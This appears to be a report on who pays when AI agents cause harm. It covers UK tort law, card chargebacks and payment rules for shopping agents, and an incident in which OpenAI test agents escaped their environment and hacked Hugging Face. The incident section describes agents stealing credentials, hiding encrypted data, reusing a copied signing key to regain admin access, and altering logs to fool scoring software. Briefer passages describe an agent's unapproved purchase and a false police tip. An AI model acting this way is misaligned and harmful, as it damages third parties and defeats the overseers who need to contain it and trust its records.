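The Taskforce's most important statement about agents, reported in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, is that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons concludes from this that more autonomy makes a developer's liability more likely. But A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce also accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable unless tort law develops further.

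The draft makes these passages easier to reconcile. According to HSF Kramer, the Taskforce discussed autonomous behaviour there as part of causation, asking whether an AI system's unexpected behaviour could break the link between a company's carelessness and the harm. It thought courts would be slow to accept that it did. On this reading, a deployer cannot easily escape liability by arguing that the agent chose the action itself, but the claimant still has to prove a duty of care and a breach. California passed a similar rule in 2025, AB 316. According to DLA Piper, it bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but still lets them dispute causation and foreseeability.

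### What a claimant would have to prove

An English court would probably hold a company responsible for what a chatbot says if the company presents it as speaking on its behalf. Slaughter and May report that a business may give this impression just by offering the chatbot on its own website. But the Taskforce looks for carelessness in how the chatbot was designed, tested and deployed, not in the wrong answer itself. Under that approach, Moffatt might have needed evidence of how Air Canada tested its chatbot. A&O Shearman adds that a company is less likely to be responsible for answers it clearly labels as AI-generated and unreviewed.

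The landlord in the boiler example, whom an agent falsely accused of not paying, would face a different test. According to Mishcon de Reya's account of the final statement, a person publishes a defamatory AI statement by taking part in its publication or authorising it. This is more likely if someone reviewed the text first or used the AI to publish to the public in the course of business. The boiler firm's agent sent a private email that nobody at the firm had read, so the landlord would have to argue that the instruction to tidy the records authorised the email.

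Causation can be difficult to prove. A claimant usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If the claim is that a deployer left out a safeguard, that means establishing what the agent would have done with it. A&O Shearman report that experts could run simulations with different inputs or guardrails. If a defendant failed to keep records, a court could draw inferences or treat the claimant's evidence more favourably.

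In its final statement, the Taskforce added another rule that may help claims against several companies. Mishcon de Reya explain that when several careless parties contribute to one harm, and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it, a claimant may need to prove only that a party "materially contributed to the damage". English courts already apply this rule in some industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not cover AI. It would help against a deployer and a booking company that each admit some carelessness but blame the other, though the claimant would still have to prove that both were careless.

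Claimants who were careless themselves may recover less. The Taskforce's examples, which Pinsent Masons quote, include a user who ignores warnings or fails to intervene when errors first appear. A court might also reduce damages for a company that kept no independent backup, though a claimant's carelessness can never remove the defendant's liability entirely.

### Losses of money alone

Recovery is most doubtful for pure economic loss, which agents are likely to cause when they delete records or cancel bookings. According to the Taskforce's draft, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, English law imposes no liability for economic harm without a "special relationship", in which one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. Such a relationship will "generally (but not always)" involve a contract. Mishcon de Reya found the Taskforce's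 position largely unchanged in the final statement.

Moffatt's loss was purely economic too, but a customer who asks an airline about its fares has a direct relationship with it. According to HSF Kramer, a company can assume responsibility to a group, such as the visitors to its website, without knowing who they are. The people who found no car at the rental counter after the PocketOS deletion had no direct relationship with any of the software companies.

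A court could extend the special relationship to cover people like these. The Taskforce expects judges to develop the law case by case, and the words "but not always" allow for this extension. But A&O Shearman point out that English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class of people. An agent that can write to anyone and use any website could affect such a class.

Product liability would not fill this gap. In Britain, strict liability for defective products probably covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, and then only for death, injury and damage to private property. The European Union's new rules cover software, but they do not provide general compensation for financial losses either.

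SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that victims have remedies even without special AI legislation. This is convincing for injured patients and for customers with a contract, but much less so for a stranger who loses only money. Without negligence or a contract, as HSF Kramer put it, the loss "lies where it falls", so the person who suffered it bears it.

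### Court rulings on agents

No court or tribunal appears to have awarded compensation in 2025 or 2026 for something an AI agent did. The pending American lawsuits that Axios describes mostly concern health insurers' decisions to deny care and ChatGPT's conversations with users.

The closest ruling concerned Perplexity, an AI company whose browser has an assistant that can buy goods on Amazon for users. Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, that barred the assistant from its website. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon had relied on federal and Californian laws against unauthorised access to computers. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court left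 its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit refused a company a temporary remedy for an agent's actions but did not decide who pays when an agent causes harm. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges noted the limits of their holding. The court attributed the agent's access to the person who gave it the task, whereas Rivers had attributed the chatbot to the company that put it on its website. If other courts applied the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to compensation, injured people would have to claim against users, who may have less money than the companies behind the agents.

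Claims against companies will probably depend on negligence for now. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Anat Lior, another law professor, thinks claimants can sometimes prove carelessness without examining the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone.

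Such an inference is harder to draw when careful companies also have accidents. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties. An agent might take a stranger's place in a class even though its deployer tested and monitored it properly. If nobody was careless, a negligence claim would fail even if the logs were complete and the defendant was known.

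## Unwanted purchases: who refunds what a shopping agent bought

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs. Without his approval, Operator ordered a dozen through a grocery delivery service, which cost him about $31 in total.

Few people would go to court over $31, and customers who paid by card usually don't have to. They can dispute the payment and ask their bank to reverse it, which is called a chargeback, without proving that anyone was careless. But a chargeback only moves the loss to someone else, often the seller, and the card networks wrote their dispute rules for people who do their own shopping.

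### How a chargeback works

A chargeback involves five parties. The cardholder pays with a card from an issuing bank. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects that bank to the merchant's bank, which collects card payments for the merchant. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that sells dispute services to merchants, explains what each of them does and pays. For the eggs, the steps would be:

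1. The cardholder tells the issuing bank that the charge is wrong. Visa directs cardholders with questions about a transaction to the bank that issued the card.
2. The issuing bank decides whether to credit the cardholder and what kind of dispute it is. At first it pays the credit from its own money.
3. The bank sends the dispute through the network, with a code for the reason. The network's rules determine who bears the loss.
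4. The merchant's bank takes the money back from the delivery service. If the merchant cannot pay, its bank bears the loss.
5. The merchant accepts the chargeback or contests it with evidence, such as an order confirmation and proof of delivery. If the merchant wins, it gets the money back.

The delivery service can avoid most of this by giving an ordinary refund.

The company behind the agent has no role in this procedure. Chargeflow finds no card network rule that makes an agent's deployer liable for a chargeback, even when the agent caused the problem. Fowler could have asked OpenAI for the money, but he would have had to rely on its goodwill or its consumer terms, which in 2026 left such risks with the user.

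### Two complaints about the same purchase

A cardholder can tell the bank "I did not authorise this" or "this is not what I asked for". Banks treat these as different disputes, and the merchant needs different evidence to answer each.

The first complaint alleges fraud. In an ordinary online sale, the merchant bears the loss unless it wins the dispute. The bank that issued the card bears the loss instead if it authenticated the buyer through 3-D Secure, the system behind the codes and app prompts that shoppers sometimes get at checkout. Agents tend to fail this check, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. The bank's software can analyse up to 150 pieces of data, including the buyer's device, location and typing rhythm, and an agent running in a data centre looks suspicious. The agent also cannot receive a code by text message. A merchant that accepts the payment without the check still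 bears the risk.

In the second complaint, the customer accepts that the agent was allowed to buy something. Card networks have a dispute category for goods that don't match the seller's description, which would cover a customer who ordered twelve eggs and received ten. Fowler's eggs didn't match his instruction, which the seller never saw, but they presumably matched the seller's description. Chargeflow expects merchants to lose such disputes unless they can show that the order matched both the listing and the user's permission. The delivery service could easily produce the listing, but it would probably have to get a record of the permission from the agent's deployer.

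FBT Gibbons expects many disputes to involve "authorized access combined with disputed execution", which fits neither complaint well. The networks also have trouble classifying the payment. They distinguish between payments in which the cardholder takes part and payments that a merchant starts with the cardholder's earlier permission, such as a monthly subscription. A user might tell an agent to buy a coat when its price falls, and the agent might do so three weeks later from a shop the user has never visited. That payment fits neither type, because the user took no part in it and the shop had no earlier permission.

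According to Chargeflow, the code a bank gives a dispute reflects what the cardholder claims, whatever role the agent played. Two customers with identical egg orders could therefore get different results if they described the problem differently. Fowler had a stronger case than most because he never asked Operator to buy anything. If he had written "get me some cheap eggs", he would have authorised a purchase and could only have objected to the price.

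### Authority under US law

Two federal regulations limit what American consumers owe for unauthorised payments. Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers. Under both, whether a payment counts as unauthorised depends on what authority the person making it had.

As Chargeflow summarises Regulation Z, a credit card is used without authorisation if the person using it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority comes with the task, so a person sent to buy a coat can presumably pay the sales tax. Apparent authority arises when the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe permission exists. Operator had no actual authority to buy eggs, and a request to search doesn't normally imply permission to buy. But the delivery service presumably received an ordinary order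 from a customer's account, paid for with a valid card, so it could argue that the agent had apparent authority.

Regulation E is more favourable to the consumer in one respect, because only actual authority counts, as FBT Gibbons explains. But its definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave access to the account. In FBT Gibbons' example, a consumer tells an agent to buy a replacement filter, and it buys the wrong one at twice the price. Because the consumer gave the agent access and a general task, the payment may count as authorised, and the consumer would then lose the regulation's protection for unauthorised transfers. Someone who let an agent use a debit card only for price comparisons might have the same problem.

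The word "person" is also a difficulty because an AI agent is not a legal person, so a bank could treat its payment as the cardholder's own. A consumer might instead argue that the deployer is the person who made the payment and that the deployer exceeded its permission. Regulators have not applied either definition to AI agents, and Chargeflow calls this an open question.

In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation E, began to reconsider who may access a consumer's financial data as their representative, and whether such a representative must act in the consumer's interest. FBT Gibbons points out that the outcome will affect which companies can run shopping agents but won't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong filter.

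If every purchase outside the user's instructions counts as unauthorised, people who regret a purchase can blame the agent, and the bank usually has no record of the conversation to check their claim against. But treating access to the card as authority for any purchase gives a user who carefully limits an agent no more protection than one who sets no limits.

### Visa's rules for registered agents

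Visa has set rules on this for its own network. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's first framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. The 24 October edition of the rules covers these payments in section 4.1.23. That section applies to registered agent providers, which must verify their users' identities and pay with tokens, which are substitute card numbers issued by the network. According to Visa's description for developers, each token belongs to one agent, and users authenticate their instructions with a passkey, a login stored on their own device and often unlocked with a face or fingerprint.

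According to Chargeflow's summary of the main duties, the provider must get the cardholder's consent before its agent stores a card or acts on instructions. The instructions must have an expiry date, and the agent may buy only within the criteria the cardholder set. An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days, and repeat orders need separate consent.

Rule 4.1.23.10 then makes the cardholder responsible for any action that the agent provider takes, as if the cardholder had made the payment. Taken literally, this includes a purchase that breaks the cardholder's criteria. Visa can disqualify a provider that breaks the rules, but this doesn't refund the cardholder. The section contains no procedure for disputes about agents, so banks have to use the ordinary ones. Visa has not told them how much weight to give the new rule.

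Visa's rule is in tension with Regulation Z, the federal rule under which a payment's authorisation depends on the agent's authority, because it holds the cardholder responsible for a registered agent whether or not the agent had authority. But Visa describes its rules as governing the financial institutions in its network, and they cannot take away rights that federal law gives consumers. If a court found that the egg purchase was unauthorised, the issuing bank would still have to apply the legal limit on what its customer owes.

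The rule may therefore matter most in disputes between the bank and the merchant. A merchant could cite it to argue that the cardholder had in effect made the payment. If the merchant won but federal law still protected the customer, the issuing bank would bear the loss. The outcome depends on how banks apply the rule.

### Signed mandates as evidence

Several companies want to settle such disputes with better records. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and now develops it with the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. AP2 records the user's permission in digitally signed documents called mandates. The user's device signs a mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the user's key signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

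FBT Gibbons describes an intent mandate, which contains the user's conditions, and a cart mandate for the particular purchase. In Chargeflow's later description, a checkout mandate records the purchase details and the user's consent, and a payment mandate approves a specific amount. In either version, a bank can compare what the user signed with what the agent bought.

Suppose the user signs a mandate for a dozen eggs at no more than $10, including delivery. If the agent pays $31, the mandate shows that it broke the limit. If it pays $9 and the user later denies having authorised anything, the merchant can use the same mandate as evidence. The signature also offers some protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to redirect an agent, because changing a signed mandate invalidates the signature.

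But a mandate cannot show whether the agent understood the user. Suppose the user asks for cheap eggs, and the agent writes a mandate with a $35 limit, which the user approves without reading closely. If the agent then buys eggs for $31, the purchase matches the mandate. The bank can prove that the user approved up to $35, but it cannot tell that the agent set that limit by misreading "cheap", so the record favors the merchant over the user.

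TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, a company newsletter, gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend "under $500 at travel merchants", and the agent books the wrong flight. The account is valid, the price is under the limit and the airline processes the booking correctly. To resolve the dispute, somebody would need to know what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and why it chose that flight. Visa's 120-day confirmation preserves the booking but not the agent's reasoning. A log of the conversation would help more, but the deployer holds it and may not want to give a bank evidence of its own product's mistake.

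In the opinion article *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A signed spending limit can settle whether the user authorized the agent to spend. Whether the user authorized it to judge becomes a question whenever they leave it a choice, and people use shopping agents largely to avoid making every choice themselves.

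### Approving each purchase

Users could also approve every purchase just before the agent pays. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced such a system on 13 November, initially for American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. The user adds a credit card once. Before each payment, they see the items, the total and the chosen card, and approve the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a token, so neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real card number.

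The forum post *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), Park's (박정환) Korean summary of the Wallet's terms and help page, reports that an approval covers only the merchant, items, amount, card and delivery details on the screen. If anything important changes before payment, the user has to approve again. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for a gift costing about $100. The agent proposes a set of herbs for $59.97 before tax, then asks the user to approve the $66.30 total.

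The Wallet would probably have prevented the egg purchase by showing Fowler the $31 total and letting him refuse. But if he had tapped "approve" without looking, that same step would have weakened his claim. OpenAI says cardholders keep their existing protections for eligible disputes, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives a defective item as an example. That example doesn't cover an item that works but that the user didn't really want.

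According to Chargeflow's summary of OpenAI's terms, OpenAI neither decides nor funds refunds or chargebacks for what its agent buys, unless the law requires it. OpenAI is not the merchant, though it may share its records of a purchase. The merchant handles refunds and cancellations, and the card issuer handles disputes. The user also has to match the records, because a receipt may show the last four digits of the payment token instead of the card's, and a merchant that searches by card number may not find the order.

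The seller is also responsible under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI built with the payment company Stripe to let agents send orders directly to merchants. Chargeflow reports that the seller is the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale and takes the payment, and that it manages refunds and chargebacks. Payments under the protocol use a token that works only for one merchant and one cart total, which limits how much an agent can overspend but doesn't stop it from buying something the user didn't want.

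Mastercard's Agent Pay likewise controls access and keeps records but sets no refund rules. It ties each token to a registered agent and, before the sale, records what the buyer intended to buy. PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale* describes "verifiable intent", apparently Mastercard's name for this record, as tamper-resistant and meant to help resolve disputes. Mastercard has not published how banks should treat a disputed agent purchase, and FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules. Banks therefore have to use the rules for stored cards and ordinary disputes.

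Approval screens may not protect users for long. OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and delegate purchases in advance, and *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the company expects users to delegate more over time. In June, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reported a similar prediction from Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product officer. He suggested that after a thousand approvals, an agent might ask whether the user would like it to stop asking for approval.

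Under Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, consumers using an agent for the first time would explicitly choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet conditions such as a maximum price, or none. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on the proposal. Chargeflow notes that it doesn't determine who pays for a chargeback, although a record of the consumer's choice could become evidence in one.

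### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

American Express went further than the other networks when it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection on 14 April 2026. The company promises to protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, even when the merchant made no mistake. A cardholder whose agent misread an instruction would not have to dispute the charge under a category meant for fraud or faulty goods.

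American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions. The protection applies to credit cards the company issues in the United States. The agent must be registered with American Express and send it a purchase intent the cardholder has authenticated. An error is covered if the purchase deviates from this intent. The cardholder must first try to return the item, where possible. The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges directly caused by the error, which might include the cost of posting an unwanted coat back to the shop.

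American Express may refuse a claim if the request was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A claim over "cheap eggs" could easily be refused on the same grounds, but one over "a dozen eggs for less than $10" would not. Users who want the protection would have to write instructions that someone else can check.

The protection also doesn't cover purchases like Fowler's, because it applies when an agent departs from a purchase intent that the cardholder approved, and he had approved none. American Express intends to give payment tokens only to verified agents after such an approval, so the payment should fail. If it went through anyway, the cardholder would probably need to use the ordinary dispute process, which remains available.

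The protection does not appear to be in force yet. American Express says it will offer it "in the future", with full terms and a list of registered agents to follow. It also lists the specifications for registering agents as still under development. In November, ChatGPT Wallet became the first product to connect to American Express's agent system, but in its announcement OpenAI promises only the card's existing protections.

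American Express can make such a promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it issues many of its own cards and runs the network they use. Visa would need thousands of issuing banks to agree. American Express has not said whether it would absorb the cost itself or try to recover it from merchants, and Chargeflow advises merchants to check their contracts.

### The eggs by four payment routes

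Some agents pay with stablecoins instead of cards. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, developed x402, a protocol that lets an agent receive a payment request from a website and pay it in stablecoins without human involvement. The payment settles immediately, and nobody has a right to reverse it. FBT Gibbons notes that many issuers can freeze tokens, but most do so only when a court or the authorities request it. Escrow, in which somebody holds the money until the buyer accepts the goods, could restore some protection, but only if the parties arrange it before the payment.

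The table assumes that the user asked only for a search and that the agent bought the eggs for $31 anyway.

| Payment route | What the user can do | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary card | Tell the issuing bank that the payment was unauthorised. | The delivery service, if the bank accepts the claim. The user, if the bank decides that access to the account gave the agent authority. |
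| Visa card through a registered agent | Make the same claim, although Visa's rule treats the payment as the user's own. | Probably the user. The issuing bank might bear it if federal law treats the payment as unauthorised. |
| American Express card with agent protection in force | Try to return the eggs, then claim for an agent error. | American Express, if the user had approved a purchase with a clear price limit and the agent exceeded it. Otherwise the ordinary dispute rules apply. |
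| Stablecoin | Ask the seller for a refund. | The user, unless the seller agrees. |

The Visa route has the strictest identity checks of any current route, but its users may have less protection than someone who gave an agent a card number. Visa could defend this by arguing that unwanted purchases should be rarer because a registered agent must have the cardholder's consent and stay within set criteria, but that doesn't help a user whose agent ignored the criteria.

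### Merchants' objections and the networks' reply

Merchants object that they pay for mistakes they could neither see nor prevent. The grocery service received a valid order and delivered the eggs. In a chargeback it loses the money, usually loses the eggs, and pays a fee. The company whose agent misread the request keeps its subscription income. Chargeflow has a commercial interest in alarming merchants, but its description of who pays follows from the ordinary rules for online sales.

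Merchants also lack their usual evidence. To show that a customer placed an order, a shop might cite the customer's device and internet address, or the pages they viewed before buying. When an agent places the order, the device and address may be those of the deployer's servers, and there may be no browsing history. One of Visa's procedures lets merchants answer a fraud claim by matching such details to the customer's earlier undisputed orders. If an agent placed those orders too, the match may fail or prove little.

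Frequent disputes can also get a merchant into trouble with the card networks. In the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region, Visa's monitoring programme generally applies when a merchant's fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 in a month and 1.5% of its online Visa sales. A shop with 100,000 online Visa orders a month and a dispute rate of 0.6% would have 600 disputes. If agents placed 20,000 of those orders and customers disputed 6% of them, the total would rise to 1,680, above both thresholds. Chargeflow invented these rates as an illustration, and no public figures exist for disputes about agents. If customers dispute agent purchases no more often than others, the objection is much weaker.

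Ortutay and Sweet report that banks fear fraud claims from customers who gave an agent their card and then deny having authorised the purchase. Honest customers may also fail to recognise a charge because they never saw the shop, and a bank cannot easily tell them from people who want the goods for free.

The networks reply that they can keep their basic rules and improve the records. Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa would still ask whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He conceded that in some cases both might have acted properly but "something happened in the middle". Visa's answer is to prevent such cases by changing its tokens and collecting more data, alongside spending limits, approval steps and lists of approved merchants.

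Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol supplies some of this data. FBT Gibbons describes three signed items that an agent presents to a merchant, which show that the network has approved the agent, link it to a known customer, and protect the payment details from tampering. If a merchant accepts a verified agent with an authenticated token and the cardholder later claims fraud, the issuing bank typically bears the loss.

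This answers much of the merchants' concern about fraud. It helps less when an agent misreads an instruction, where everybody agrees that the agent was genuine and had permission to buy something. Chargeflow reports that the head of agentic commerce at Worldpay, a payment processor, wrote in a July analysis that liability follows the existing token rules when agents sign in through the networks' programmes. The hard cases fall short of fraud, such as when an agent misunderstands an order. Visa's October rules still contain no procedure for them.

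Merchants could try to move the cost to deployers by contract. Chargeflow suggests that shops that have a direct agreement with an agent platform ask for access to the platform's records and an indemnity for agent errors. A large retailer might get an indemnity, but a small shop whose website an agent visits has no agreement to negotiate.

Perplexity has instead made itself the merchant of record for purchases through its Buy With Pro service, according to *Perplexity vs OpenAI ACP*, a comparison by Justt, another company that handles chargebacks. Chargebacks therefore go to the company that ran the shopping tool, which can examine what went wrong and has a financial reason to fix it. The shop avoids the chargeback but gives up control of the payment and checkout data, and it may never learn why a customer complained.

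## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: victims who never used the agent

OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack, in an environment meant to be closed. The agents got out and, in July 2026, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people. They copied private data and took login credentials. Unlike a shop that loses a card dispute, Hugging Face had no sale to cancel.

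OpenAI was the developer, deployer and only user of these agents, so its victims, unlike PocketOS, did not face several companies that could blame each other. But for a week after the intrusion, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents had carried it out.

*Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents had accessed four public services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI describes two of these in some detail in its technical report. On Modal, a cloud computing service, the agents took over a customer's container, a sealed-off space for running a program, and worked from there. On a storage platform that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", the agents used a login that one of the platform's users had exposed on the internet, and kept files in that user's account from 9 to 13 July.

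### What each victim needed

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and did most of the repair before it knew who was responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, which left part of the repair to them.

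OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate the agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded from these matches that its agents were probably responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

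The victims needed different things, and they did not all get them.

| Victim | What it needed | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The identity of the intruder, a full account of its actions, clean systems and money for the work | It cleaned its own systems. OpenAI identified itself and contributed to the published account. Neither company has announced a payment. |
| Owners of private datasets on Hugging Face | To learn which files the agents had copied and where the copies went | Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly. |
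| The Modal customer | To learn that outsiders had controlled its container, and to secure and check it | Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact. There is no public sign of any other help for the customer. |
| The Organization 1 user | A new login and the removal of the agents' files | OpenAI began a process to preserve the publicly accessible files as evidence and remove them. |

Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had published an entry point that anyone on the internet could use without logging in. He also said that the agents did not compromise Modal's platform (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). This reassured Modal's other customers but did not help the one whose container the agents had taken over.

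In the PocketOS case, somebody had to find a surviving copy of deleted data. Most of the repair here was different, because Hugging Face still had its data but the agents had copies too. The stolen credentials had to be invalidated, any changes reversed and the copies tracked down. Some copies were hard to recognise. According to OpenAI, one agent took a private archive of test material, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face. An owner can have such a copy deleted once somebody finds it, but cannot know whether a stranger downloaded it first.

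### Why execution traces are a remedy

An execution trace is a step-by-step record of an agent's work, including the commands it sent, the results it received and, in some cases, the reasoning it wrote down. A victim's own logs record what happened on its machines, but not where the agent put a file afterwards or which other agents received a stolen password.

Hugging Face obtained part of this record without OpenAI's help. While stopping the intrusion, it retrieved agent logs from the outside server the agents were using as a base. It used these logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Safeguards on the commercial AI models it first tried blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran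 an open model on its own computers instead.

The reconstruction made the repair much smaller. Hugging Face could establish that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and had read some records about search queries, so it did not have to tell every customer to assume their data had been accessed. Suppose a company has 2,000 passwords and keys, and a trace shows that an agent read 40 of them. The company can replace those 40 immediately and the rest over the following weeks. Without a trace, it has to either replace all 2,000 at once, which may interrupt its services, or risk leaving some stolen keys working.

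On 13 July, agents copied the key that one of OpenAI's internal servers used to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, agents in a separate test found the key among files the earlier agents had left behind, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Deleting the administrator accounts the first agents had created would not have prevented this, because somebody also had to know that they had copied the key.

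Traces can also correct a victim's theory of what the intruder wanted, which affects where the victim looks for damage. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, read the agents' written reasoning and reached a different conclusion. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers. An investigator looking only for stolen answers might have overlooked copied scoring code.

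But a trace can be incomplete or false. Some of the agents altered records of their earlier activity to hide cheating from the scoring software. Hugging Face compared the logs it recovered with its own platform's logs, which is a reasonable protection against such changes. METR (2026) noted gaps in the transcripts it first received, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set on 15 and 16 August, about a month after the intrusion. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators of future incidents to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves. A victim who only wants to repair the damage needs less than this, but within days.

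Publishing traces of this kind in full would expose other people's passwords, private data and working methods of attack. Hugging Face said one advantage of using an open model was that none of the credentials left its own computers. A developer could avoid most of the danger by sending each victim only the part that concerns its systems and data. That would be enough for repair, but not for researchers who want to study how hundreds of agents came to act together.

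### Hugging Face's two demands

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted the traces made public for those researchers. He also asked OpenAI to commit $100 million of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build defences against attacks by AI. According to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, and Delangue had not sued.

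OpenAI has since met part of the first demand. It gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, including the agents' unedited reasoning. It also published short extracts in a 26 August post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These disclosures fall well short of a public release of every trace. Forlini found OpenAI's technical report less technical than Hugging Face's and noted that it left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

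There is no public sign that OpenAI has agreed to the second demand. In its August post, OpenAI promised stronger isolation for its own tests, more monitoring, changes to training and clearer rules on who can stop a test. It had also paused some training and kept its largest planned run of one kind on hold, at what it called significant cost. In Hopkins and colleagues' terms, all of this is prevention. It may protect others from similar harm, but it doesn't pay for any of Hugging Face's investigation.

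The $100 million in computing power was for people building security tools, most of whom the agents had never harmed. Delangue did not present it as the sum of Hugging Face's losses, so it would not have been compensation in the usual sense either. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes the two demands as an attempt to treat the incident as a problem for the whole field. Some security researchers disagreed and blamed a badly configured test environment. If they are right, there is less reason for an industry-wide programme and more reason to make OpenAI pay for Hugging Face's losses, because a configuration mistake is the kind of carelessness negligence law covers.

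ABC7's *Nvidia is buying AI startup that was hacked by OpenAI models* (2026) reports that on 3 September the chipmaker Nvidia announced it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The computing power Delangue had asked for was worth less than 1% of that price. Whatever Hugging Face spent on the clean-up evidently did not stop the sale, and it would need OpenAI's computers less under Nvidia's ownership.

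In a voluntary settlement, the victim doesn't have to prove fault, and the companies can exchange evidence while the repair is still under way, as these two did on 20 July. A lawsuit might have made OpenAI's lawyers more cautious about what the company published. But a court can order a company to hand over its records, while Delangue could only ask for them. OpenAI decided which transcripts to share and with whom, and it limited METR and Redwood's investigation to one week of the agents' activity.

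### Slower notice: Medicare and the Philadelphia police

Other victims waited much longer to hear from a developer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

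Both judgements can be true. The effects were minor because of what the agent happened to do, and nobody in the government could have limited them before September. If an agent had copied patients' records, the patients would have gone months without a warning. The government also could not have checked whether the agent had changed anything, and if an organisation keeps logs for only a few weeks, they might have been gone by the time it knew to look.

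In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

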